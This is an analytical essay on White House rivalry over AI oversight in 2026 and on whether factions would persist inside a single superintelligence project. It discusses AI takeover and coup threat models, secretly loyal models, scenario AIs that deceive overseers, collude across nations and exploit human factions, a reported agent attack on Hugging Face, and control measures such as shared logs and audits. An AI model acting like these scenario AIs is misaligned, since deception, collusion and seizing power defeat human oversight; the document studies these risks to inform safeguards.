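David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI czar until March and still advises him. He wanted few new rules and said existing laws on fraud and product liability were largely sufficient. His firm has stakes in Elon Musk's SpaceX and in many AI start-ups, although ethics officials made it sell some of its AI holdings. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but does not report that they found anything improper.

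Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, often pushed for more scrutiny. Bessent was worried about the banks. The Associated Press's *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology* reports that in April he and the head of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. More scrutiny would also have given this camp more authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) describes a draft order under which Cairncross's office would have helped design the tests, and the Treasury would have run a partnership to find flaws in the software of banks and utilities.

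The Pentagon's position is less clear. In May The Daily Beast, relaying a Politico report, placed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his research chief, Emil Michael, among the more cautious officials, because they feared that China could exploit American AI. In October *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) grouped Michael with Sacks as wary of a slowdown and of rules that might reduce competition. Michael may have changed his mind, or unnamed officials may have misdescribed him to one of the reporters.

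### Who tests the models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the main government body that tested models before release. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that officials were concerned about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the government. His removal therefore had more to do with Anthropic than with rivalry between agencies.

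On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI would give CAISI early access to their models. By 11 May the announcement was gone from the department's website, and officials gave no explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed people later told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted in Hindustan Times.

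The removal may have been ordinary coordination, since the order would create its own review. But the same sources said Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Foreign competition doesn't explain such duplication well.

### The cancelled order

Officials had spent months negotiating the order with the companies. The order would have asked them to voluntarily let the government examine powerful models before release. One version allowed up to 90 days for this, but some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). An unnamed official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to take part.

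On 21 May Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Unnamed officials said that Sacks had persuaded him in a last-minute call, which surprised Wiles and Bessent. Officials were surprised partly because Sacks had told them he could accept the order. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also lobbied against the order.

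Wiles and Bessent urged Trump to reconsider, and at the start of June he signed a narrower version. Under it, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The 30-day limit was a third of the longest in the drafts, but about twice what some companies had wanted. Sacks's call delayed the order by less than two weeks and affected its contents more than its date.

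Soon after the signing, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. CAISI continued testing privately. OpenAI, which had worked with CAISI for years, publicly asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities.

The intelligence agencies gained influence over the summer. By late August the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had a key role in the new reviews. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director made this demand on the record. But in October Curi's sources said that the Commerce Department was managing the reviews, which had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

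Safety tests had little influence on some of the year's biggest AI decisions. By mid-July the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the Anthropic decision to a "war of influence" among people close to Trump, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, with little effect on the decision. Rivalry is only part of the reason, because there is also no law requiring officials or companies to listen to CAISI.

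### The daily meetings and the stalled regulator

After the May dispute, Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss risks and possible safeguards, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. The NSA and the CIA contributed to some of the evaluations, and senior health officials sometimes joined the meetings to discuss biological weapons. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July made officials more afraid of models that nobody could control. They tried to persuade Trump to take a more active approach, with little success.

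In August they had another plan for him to consider. Demis Hassabis, chief scientist of Google's parent company, had proposed a body funded by AI companies that would set standards for them, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. A draft order to create such a body circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cites two people who had seen the draft.

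Many executives supported the idea, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, each told Trump they did not support it, according to the Journal's sources. They were concerned about who would sit on the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The objection was reasonable, even if it also suited their businesses, because companies that pay for a regulator may be able to shape its rules. Sacks also publicly opposed any new regulatory body. Trump did not approve the plan.

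On 14 September Trump said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". A few hours later he phoned an event where Sacks and Huang were on stage together, and Huang put him on speaker. Advisers were competing to please one leader, so Wiles and Bessent could organise meetings every day and still lose to someone who could reach Trump directly by phone. The same kind of competition appeared in the German rocket programme, and it can occur under very different governments.

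### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to begin bringing the government's AI work together. In early October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Its co-chair is Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

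The task force has to plan for threats that AI makes possible and report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), citing the Journal, lists preventing excessive rules as another aim. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" about the need to win, but Curi describes a group whose membership reflects the administration's competing camps. The committee gives these camps a place to settle their differences, but it doesn't remove them. Kupor also suggested that several agencies might eventually divide AI regulation among themselves, which would leave each with its own authority to defend.

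The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, so its 120 days should end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Ashley Gold, 2026). The study covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models. Sacks left his job as czar to co-chair a White House technology council, apparently this one. If so, Sacks, a leading opponent of new regulation, will help oversee the main study of the risks.

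Clayton may allow companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation, which would revive the idea of an industry regulator, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The Justice Department has also formed an AI task force, but it seems intended to work with Clayton's task force rather than compete with it. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains that it absorbed an older group, will coordinate the department's cases and will be the department's main contact with Clayton's task force.

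On 3 December members of the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the administration: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
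| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for making sure that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These are the task force's most concrete results so far. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) points out, so whether companies meet the deadlines depends on their goodwill and on how much trouble Trump would make for a company that ignored them.

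### The November quarrel over chips

Members of the task force and their colleagues still quarrelled in public. Bessent had spent months trying to stop Chinese companies from renting remote access to American AI chips outside China. Trump's wish for good relations with Xi Jinping slowed him down, as did advisers sceptical of a trade fight, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

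On 13 November Bessent complained on television that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department had failed to blacklist a company that American authorities accused of moving Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *‘Under the bus’*. By 16 November the department had issued the rule Bessent wanted. It wrote in the rule that it had acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual phrase that Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* (2026) quotes. Hours later Trump said he understood "both sides" and would make a decision, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026).

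This is the best-documented part of the dispute because Bessent and Trump spoke openly. But it concerned who may use American chips, and the rule does nothing to make American models safer. Bessent was also preparing that week to discuss AI safety with China, including common standards for testing models and a direct line for emergencies.

After the midterm elections, Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller, who is best known for his hard line on immigration. The Straits Times links the change to the elections, not to AI. But the officials who wanted more oversight lost an ally with daily access to Trump, much as OpenAI's safety team lost its patron when Sutskever stopped working there.

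### Delay, secrecy and weaker checks

The losers in Washington lost influence, and Burns also lost a job he had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take. Enmity was low because nobody had reason to fear prison. Sacks gave up his formal position in March but still had enough influence to stop an order in May.

Rivalry caused little rushing, and no agency is known to have hurried a model into use to get ahead of another. Its main effect was to delay checks on the technology. Companies could keep releasing models without a safety review while American officials held it up, whereas rivalry among Soviet designers delayed the rocket itself.

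Secrecy did increase. By September the White House had finished its rules for reviewing models but had not published them. In November CAISI, by then under a new name, still published no research and had no permanent director. Two unnamed former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings. Others think the closer connection might bring it attention and money. Both would help, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

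National security might justify keeping some test results private, since describing what a model can break into could help an attacker, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the review rules. This secrecy mostly kept information from the public and outside researchers, not from rival officials, so it is only modest evidence of an internal race. Sacks's call in May is better evidence, if the unnamed officials described it correctly, because it left colleagues unaware that he had turned against their plan.

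It is harder to say whether checks weakened overall. The June order was weaker than the longest draft, and outsiders now learn less about what the government finds. But more companies agreed to testing in 2026 than before, and the six that signed the accord have promised to hire auditors.

### China, the companies and the case for caution

Trump's own beliefs could have produced much of this without any factions. He repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and he said in May and September that he wanted to stay ahead of China. Rivalry among his advisers explains the reversals better than it explains the general direction. It helps explain why he cancelled a ceremony after the invitations had gone out, then signed a similar order within two weeks.

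Competition between companies also explains a good deal of the dispute. Meta and xAI had commercial reasons to oppose a regulator that their competitors might dominate. Vance was suspicious of the companies that wanted regulation, and said their requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Donations to Trump were not a reliable guide to a company's position. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump and organisations connected with him, while OpenAI was asking for a stronger CAISI. Officials complained to executives that they could hardly build a consensus when the industry disagreed and chief executives contacted Trump directly. A merged government project would have fewer chief executives lobbying the president, but in 2026 the race between companies was worsening the dispute inside the White House.

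The officials who pressed for more caution don't fit the simple race model, in which a team can improve its chances of winning only by taking fewer precautions. Bessent and Cairncross could gain authority by adding a precaution, because their offices would have to deal with an attack on a bank or a power company. Ambition can therefore lead officials to favour safety when their job is to prevent the harm. Without pressure from Bessent and Wiles, Trump might not have signed any order in June.

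Outsiders could also demand answers, which they could not do if a single group truly controlled advanced AI. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Democrats won majorities in November, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate what the technology companies have done during Trump's term.

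## A single superintelligence project: would rivalry continue inside it?

In 2026, officials in Washington quarrelled over AI that private companies owned, so no adviser could win control of it. In a single superintelligence project, control of the AI would be the main thing worth winning. Nobody has ever run such a project, so the only evidence comes from scenarios and arguments about incentives, both of which are weaker than the historical cases.

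The appeal of a single project is easy to understand. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies wanted Washington to help pace the race, according to Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. The same pressure drives the plot of AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from a nonprofit research group in which any American company that slows down loses to its domestic competitors. (One of the companies does keep its AI's reasoning readable, because it values its reputation for reliability.)

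### The Oversight Committee

The same group's best-known scenario, AI 2027, describes a merger of such companies. The group published it in April 2025 with two endings, one in which OpenBrain, a fictional American company, races ahead and one in which it slows down. The scenario is a detailed guess, not evidence of how real people would behave, and its writers say they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

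By October 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials in response. The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is only two months behind. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

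The losing side remains strong, and OpenBrain delays shutting Agent-4 down. It first turns off the shared memory that copies of the model use to communicate, and brings in several dozen outside experts. When they question the copies separately, the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read.

As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to close the most advanced projects of five trailing American companies. The companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The purpose of the merger is to stay ahead of China.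 It comes a month after the vote, so it does not cause the slowdown.

In AI 2027, the new leadership balances chief executives against officials, with the president above them. Its members have big egos and many conflicts, and they gradually realise how much power they are about to hold. The AIs will probably follow orders, but their instructions are vague about whose orders to follow. A few members fantasise about taking over the world, either by openly placing themselves at the top of the AIs' chain of command or by making the AIs secretly loyal to them, and others fear that a colleague will do it.

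Some of the people who could plot are too decent to try. Others have no such scruples, but they worry that their human allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AIs would. They would also have to deceive the safety researchers, who are trying to save everyone's lives, including the plotters' own. And a secret loyalty would be harder to hide in the new model because it reasons in plain English. The would-be plotters decide to wait, and the committee adopts approval and logging rules that make plotting harder.

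Most of these restraints would weaken as the technology improved. Members would have less reason to fear that an AI would betray them once researchers learned to make AI reliable, which they do within two months in the story. Members would also need fewer human allies once AI could do the allies' work. By February 2028, people in the story can no longer follow the newest model's reasoning directly, so they depend on an older model to check it. Better alignment would reduce the risk of an AI takeover but also remove one of the main reasons nobody attempts a human takeover.

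The project's members are rivals in the story, but they do little racing against each other. When some people beg for more time in April 2028, the project refuses because an outside competitor, DeepCent, is close behind. The members' quarrels mostly restrain them. They support different candidates in that year's presidential election, and they agree to give both major parties equal access to the AI's advice. Some agree on principle, but the agreement also depends on an unspoken threat that somebody would otherwise tell the public.

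AI 2027 suggests that this arrangement could not last. The public would eventually understand how much power the committee held and demand it back. The committee would then have to surrender its power or use AI to end democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members. It could also overrule objectors or win them over, and a note to AI 2027 gives the example of offering them a slightly larger share of power. A split committee would be better for democracy, because neither side could turn all the AIs against Congress.

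The story leaves the outcome open, although Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the group's later work, sum up the story's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The group has imagined the merged project in the most detail, but evidently does not want anyone to build it. Instead of the committee, its later work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

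### Would a human takeover end the race?

Some people think that if one member of the committee seized control, an AI takeover would at least become less likely, because nobody would be left to race against. This argument came up in an online discussion of a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson had written that work to prevent such coups would be valuable even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were working on it.

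A reader replied that this did not follow. If competition causes most of the risk of AI takeover, and a human takeover ends the competition, then preventing coups could make AI takeover, the worse disaster, more likely. On these assumptions, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen. Another reader argued that if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, anyone who thought the risk of AI takeover was above 10% would welcome a higher chance of human takeover.

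The Ottoman law on killing princes was also meant to prevent later wars, but it made the contest for the throne more desperate. One participant in the discussion made a similar point about AI: if the winner of a race can also take over personally, winning is worth more and losing is much worse, so everyone has more reason to hurry. The prospect of a human takeover would therefore intensify competition for years before a takeover could end it.

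The plotters would also have to behave recklessly. Most people would oppose a coup, so the plotters could not ask many people to supervise the AI carrying it out. They might put AI into the armed forces before anyone had tested it properly, or follow an AI's advice that they did not understand and could not show to an independent expert. An ordinary developer in a hurry may skip some checks, but can usually tell colleagues what the AI is for.

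Fear of a coup could lead people who had not planned one to behave the same way. Another participant suggested that a leader who believed in the danger might put his own allies in charge of AI companies, or speed up the race with China, so that any takeover would at least be by his side. This would be a poor bet for most people, because only one person or a small group can win, and allies may turn on each other afterwards.

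### Finnveden's partial agreement

Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research who co-wrote the coup report, accepted part of the objection. He agreed that he would expect a much lower remaining risk of AI takeover after a successful coup. The coup would end the race inside the country, though perhaps not the race between countries. It would also be some evidence that the AIs were aligned, because they had been able to take over a country and had handed power to the person who told them to do it.

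But he disagreed about which futures a human takeover would replace. A coup gives a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. If the AI doesn't use it, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

As an extreme example, suppose somebody attempts a coup in each of 100 projects. In 20 of them the AI is misaligned and would eventually have taken over even without a coup, and in the other 80 it is reliable. If the misaligned AIs keep whatever power the plotters give them, human takeovers succeed only in the 80 projects with reliable AI. The coups therefore replace safe outcomes without preventing any AI takeovers.

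A participant in the discussion challenged even the part that Finnveden had conceded, arguing that the international race would continue and that probably few people would seize power in order to stop it. The AI's apparent obedience was not very reassuring either, because a misaligned AI that had found a human leader useful in taking over one country might keep using him while it gained more power. Since almost nobody wants a coup, a country that failed to prevent one had probably neglected the precautions against it, some of which, such as good security and alignment audits, also protect against AI takeover.

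Finnveden answered that AI capable of carrying out a coup would already be very powerful. If the country had a large lead, its new ruler could soon end the international race too, and someone who had overthrown his own government would presumably be willing to do so. He accepted that this argument fails if the race is very close. He said that if an AI was using a human leader temporarily, one could call this an AI takeover from the start, though the name would not change the danger.

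It is hard to say how close the international race would be. In July 2026 Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warns that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Both may be right, since a country can develop AI quickly without putting all its resources into superintelligence. A coup in Washington would probably make China more anxious to catch up, because it would face a ruler with powerful AI and no Congress to restrain him.

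### Expected losses

The effect of adding a risk of human takeover depends heavily on which outcomes it replaces. Some invented figures, used only to test the argument, illustrate this. Suppose an AI takeover is a loss of 100, a human takeover is a loss of 10, and a future with neither is no loss. If the risk of AI takeover is 20% and there is no risk of human takeover, the expected loss is 20. Adding a 10% risk of human takeover reduces the expected loss to 11 if it only replaces AI takeovers, but increases it to 21 if it only replaces futures with neither.

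| Assumption | AI takeover | Human takeover | Neither | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 0% | 80% | 20 |
| Human takeover displaces the other outcomes in proportion | 18% | 10% | 72% | 19 |
| Human takeover displaces only safe outcomes | 20% | 10% | 70% | 21 |
| It displaces only safe outcomes, and attempts add 2 points of AI takeover | 22% | 10% | 68% | 23 |

The added human takeovers themselves cost 1, which is 10% of 10. They reduce the total loss only if they also prevent more than one percentage point of AI takeover. When they displace the other outcomes in proportion, they prevent two points, because a fifth of the futures they replace would have ended in AI takeover. In general, if p is the original risk of AI takeover and h is the added risk of human takeover, the expected loss changes by

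h × (10 − 100p),

which is negative whenever p is above 10%. The reader's threshold is therefore correct if displacement is proportional, but that is the assumption Finnveden rejected.

Even with proportional displacement, the benefit is small. It disappears if attempted coups add one percentage point to the probability of AI takeover, and if they add two, the expected loss is 21. An increase of two points is plausible. If there is a one-in-five chance of an attempt, and half of all attempts succeed, AI would need to seize power in only one attempt out of ten to produce that increase.

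The table also assumes that a human ruler who takes over never loses control to AI later. If the probability that he does is q, the average harm from a human takeover rises to 10 + 90q. With proportional displacement, the benefit is gone once q reaches one in nine. A new ruler who was still racing China might well run a risk that high.

How bad a human takeover would be relative to an AI takeover is also disputed. In a note he calls rough, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view in the title. Developers train AI to be helpful and honest, whereas a person who would seize a country is likely to be more ruthless than average, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. But an AI that took over would be one whose training had at least partly failed. Future systems may also spend much more of their training on completing tasks than on treating people well,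 which could leave them with goals that nobody values.

If an AI takeover and a human takeover each count as a loss of 100, the expected loss rises from 20 to 28 with proportional displacement. It rises to 30 if human takeovers replace only safe outcomes, and to 32 if human takeover attempts also add two percentage points to the chance of an AI takeover. Proportional displacement reduces the expected loss only when a human takeover is less than a fifth as bad as an AI takeover.

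One participant guessed that a centralised project would raise the risk of human takeover and lower the risk from misaligned AI. Suppose a merger cut the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 18% but raised the risk of human takeover by 10 percentage points. The merger would be slightly beneficial if human takeover were one-tenth as bad as AI takeover, and very harmful if the two were equally bad. People who agree on the probabilities could therefore still disagree about whether to merge, because they disagree about how bad human takeover would be.

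Some precautions avoid this trade-off. Finnveden gave the example of a government that fears a coup and therefore requires many more alignment audits, which would also help detect misaligned AI. He thought other measures against coups might make AI takeover more likely, so each needs separate examination.

### Misaligned AI among human rivals

A divided project would also be easier for a misaligned AI to exploit. One participant compared the danger to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where the invaders exploited rivalries among the peoples they conquered. Hernán Cortés, for instance, defeated the Aztecs with the help of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring enemy state. The Tlaxcalans had their own good reasons to help him, but Spain ended up ruling both peoples.

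An AI could similarly offer one faction better advice, secret information or help removing a rival. Each bargain would give the AI more access or authority. The faction's leader might know this was dangerous and still accept, because he expected his rival to accept a similar offer if he refused. He could hardly warn the arbiter without revealing that he had been discussing how to defeat a colleague.

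In AI 2027, the rivals that the AIs exploit are two states, the United States and China. Chinese leaders have given their model, DeepCent-2, a role in the armed forces and government. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to the American model that it is misaligned and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The AIs then design a peace treaty that both governments like, with an enforcement mechanism that also protects the AIs' private bargain. Around 2030, China's AI systems help overthrow the Communist Party.

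AI 2027 describes a scenario in which American diplomats tell Chinese leaders that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and the leaders suspect a trick. Factions in one project could easily make the same mistake. If the cautious faction reports that a model is deceiving its users, the faction that depends on that model may see the report as an attempt to take away its budget. The warning could be true and also benefit the cautious faction, like many of the warnings that Soviet rocket designers gave about one another's engines.

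A faction about to lose would be the most tempted to accept an AI's help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the suggestion that a misaligned AI might offer to help a weak foreign government dominate the world, since that government would have little to lose. An official who expects to be purged has similarly little to lose. An arbiter who threatens to punish the losers severely may therefore make such bargains more attractive.

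Rivalry could also expose these bargains, because people who distrust a colleague will look for evidence against him, while a united leadership might never check. But this only works if someone can judge the accusation independently. If the only capable investigator is the AI that made the offer, the accuser has little chance of proving it.

### Loyal AI in place of lieutenants

The best reason to think factions would not last is that their leaders might stop being necessary. Khrushchev needed Glushko's engines, Bayezid II needed his soldiers, and OpenAI's directors needed their staff, so their subordinates could defy them.

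Loyal AI could end a ruler's dependence on his subordinates. AI 2027 describes how a power grab might work, starting with an executive who replaces his subordinates with AI. After taking over a country, he can have an AI security service and AI officials, and no longer needs even the loyalists who helped him. Engineers could not stop a project by resigning, and generals could not hold back troops that were machines obeying only the ruler. The ruler would have no reason to practise counterbalancing. He could also get honest reports, which Mao could not get from frightened provincial officials.

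Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the usual argument for racing China. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage over the others. If so, the company, project leader or security officials who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, and a coup would be much more likely to succeed. Democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence. (Katzke and Futerman do not argue that superintelligence would really be so powerful. They take the assumption from the people who want to race.)

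Organised rivalry inside the group would probably end if everything worked as the ruler intended. But AI that replaces a ruler's lieutenants does not remove people of equal rank. If ten committee members share control of the AI, each still has nine possible rivals, and they no longer depend on the human staff whose objections used to restrain them. Factions could then be fewer but more dangerous. Rivalry would end altogether only if one member defeated the other nine or persuaded them to give up their share.

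If an AI obeys whoever holds a certain office, that office becomes more valuable to a usurper. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the term "snap coups" for sudden seizures of power by whoever controls a superintelligence. Their examples of who might carry one out include an engineer and an outside hacker, so the threat extends beyond quarrels among leaders. They doubt that a state that won an AI race, particularly a democracy, could be sure of remaining stable. Even a ruler whose AI seemed obedient could never be completely sure that it wasn't secretly loyal to someone else.

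### Before anyone has secured control

Even if loyal AI would eventually end factional rivalry, the people it would replace could anticipate this. A security chief who expected to lose his influence soon would have a reason to act before then. Selim marched on his father for a similar reason, before the favoured brother could take the throne. The ruler might promise to look after his old allies, but they could not hold him to it once AI was doing their work.

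Defeat could also be permanent. Glushko lost the argument over the Moon rocket's engines in 1962 but was running his rival's bureau twelve years later, whereas a faction that lost control of superintelligence might never get another chance. Its members would depend entirely on the winner's mercy. Enmity would therefore be high while there were still several factions, and the race formula gives the highest risk when both conditions hold.

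In a short fictional example from the coup report, the American government centralises the development of advanced AI in 2030 and puts a scientist in charge. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Then he begins to fear what Pentagon officials will do with the technology, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces adopt them, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the scientist overthrows him. He acts partly from fear of another faction, without pressure from a foreign competitor, and centralisation gave him the means.

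A faction leader inside the project would have to decide how long to test the AI before relying on it. Careful testing takes months and involves people who might object or inform a rival. The leader who skips it can move first, but is also the most likely to give power to a misaligned AI. This would be a race, with haste, secrecy and missing checks, and it could happen even if no other country had an AI programme.

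How long the danger would last depends on the speed of progress. In AI 2027, only about six months pass between the vote to slow down and the arrival of superintelligence. A short period leaves plotters less time to organise and everyone else less time to notice them or agree on rules. Slower progress gives both sides more time, but it probably favours the people who want rules, since they can work openly while plotters must keep their secret for longer.

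The danger would not make a power struggle certain. The members of the fictional committee wait because each has a tolerable share of power and a good chance of failing if he tries to take more. Real people might do the same, but their restraint would depend on trust, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, and a false rumour of a coup could destroy that trust.

Before anyone is clearly ahead, even ambitious members have a reason to accept limits on everyone, because each is more likely to be the victim of a coup than to lead one. The coup report uses this reasoning to argue that powerful people could agree on protections and then keep each other in check. A member who believes he is about to win has much less reason to agree, so the limits would need to be in place before anyone reaches that point.

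## Rules to restrain rivalry inside a single project

Dividing authority over a single AI project is the obvious way to stop one person from seizing it, but it can also encourage factions, because people who would lose their authority together have a reason to band together. In the 2013 race model, adding factions can raise the risk unless the factions are also less hostile to one another.

It also matters whether the designer divides the project into competing teams or divides permission to act among its members. Each team in the race model can build the AI alone, so a careless team can win. If several people must agree before the project takes a step, a careless member can't take it without the others. Most of the proposed rules divide permission in this way. However, a member with a veto can block a safety correction until his colleagues give his department more chips, and vetoes are useless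 if someone can run the AI without asking.

### Shared logs and joint approval

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee of the merged project has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must sign off on any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how the AIs should behave and whose orders they follow. Orders the committee has formally approved outrank orders from any one project leader. Under the Spec, the AIs must also not help anyone change the goals of future AIs without approval, which would be an easy way to plant a secret loyalty.

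Another rule limits secrecy by letting all members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of everything anyone asks the models. During the 2028 election campaign, this keeps members from secretly getting the AI's advice for their favourite candidates. A plotter would have to work without the AI or use it where his rivals could see it.

The logs would be very hard to read. By February 2028 the project in the story has 400,000 copies of its model thinking at 75 times human speed, which equals the thinking of 30 million people. The members would have to rely on their AI assistants to search the logs. If those assistants are copies of the same model, a faction that has corrupted the model has corrupted the assistants too. A faction that controls a data centre might also run a copy that keeps no log, so the people who run the logging system need to be independent of every member.

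Neither rule does much about haste. *AI 2027* imagines how members might justify a power grab to themselves. An executive thinks that the longer he waits, the more likely the president is to make the AIs loyal to himself. The president thinks that an unelected chief executive controls machines that keep getting smarter. Open logs might calm both men if the logs contained nothing alarming. But only the committee can read them, so they protect members from one another much better than they protect the public from the committee. The members mostly avoid the question of whether they need safeguards against their own hunger for power.

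### Audits and shared access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks. If a government does it anyway, the report lists four requirements:

- The government should centralise as little as possible, for instance by working with private companies instead of nationalising them and by letting several organisations sell access to the models.
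- Legislative committees and courts should oversee the project, ideally along with allied countries.
- Formal rules should require the AI to obey the law and forbid its use for any person's or party's political gain.
- Senior officials should be able to check one another, so that none has too much power to decide alone.

The report proposes audits to counter secrecy and skipped checks. Auditors would look for hidden objectives in a model. They would need access to its internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full change history, because inserting a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there. Security would have to work even against the most senior executives. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Staff would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model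 and keep copies in several places, so that anyone could later detect tampering. A test team would try to plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions.

Forethought also wants more people to have access to the AI's most powerful abilities. Employees and auditors would have access to its AI research abilities, and many people, including representatives of all political parties, would get its help with strategy. Hacking tools would go first to those who secure critical systems. Few people would have access to military abilities, but several government bodies would oversee their use. This sharing should reduce hostility as well as the risk of a coup, because an official who lost an argument would still have the AI's advice.

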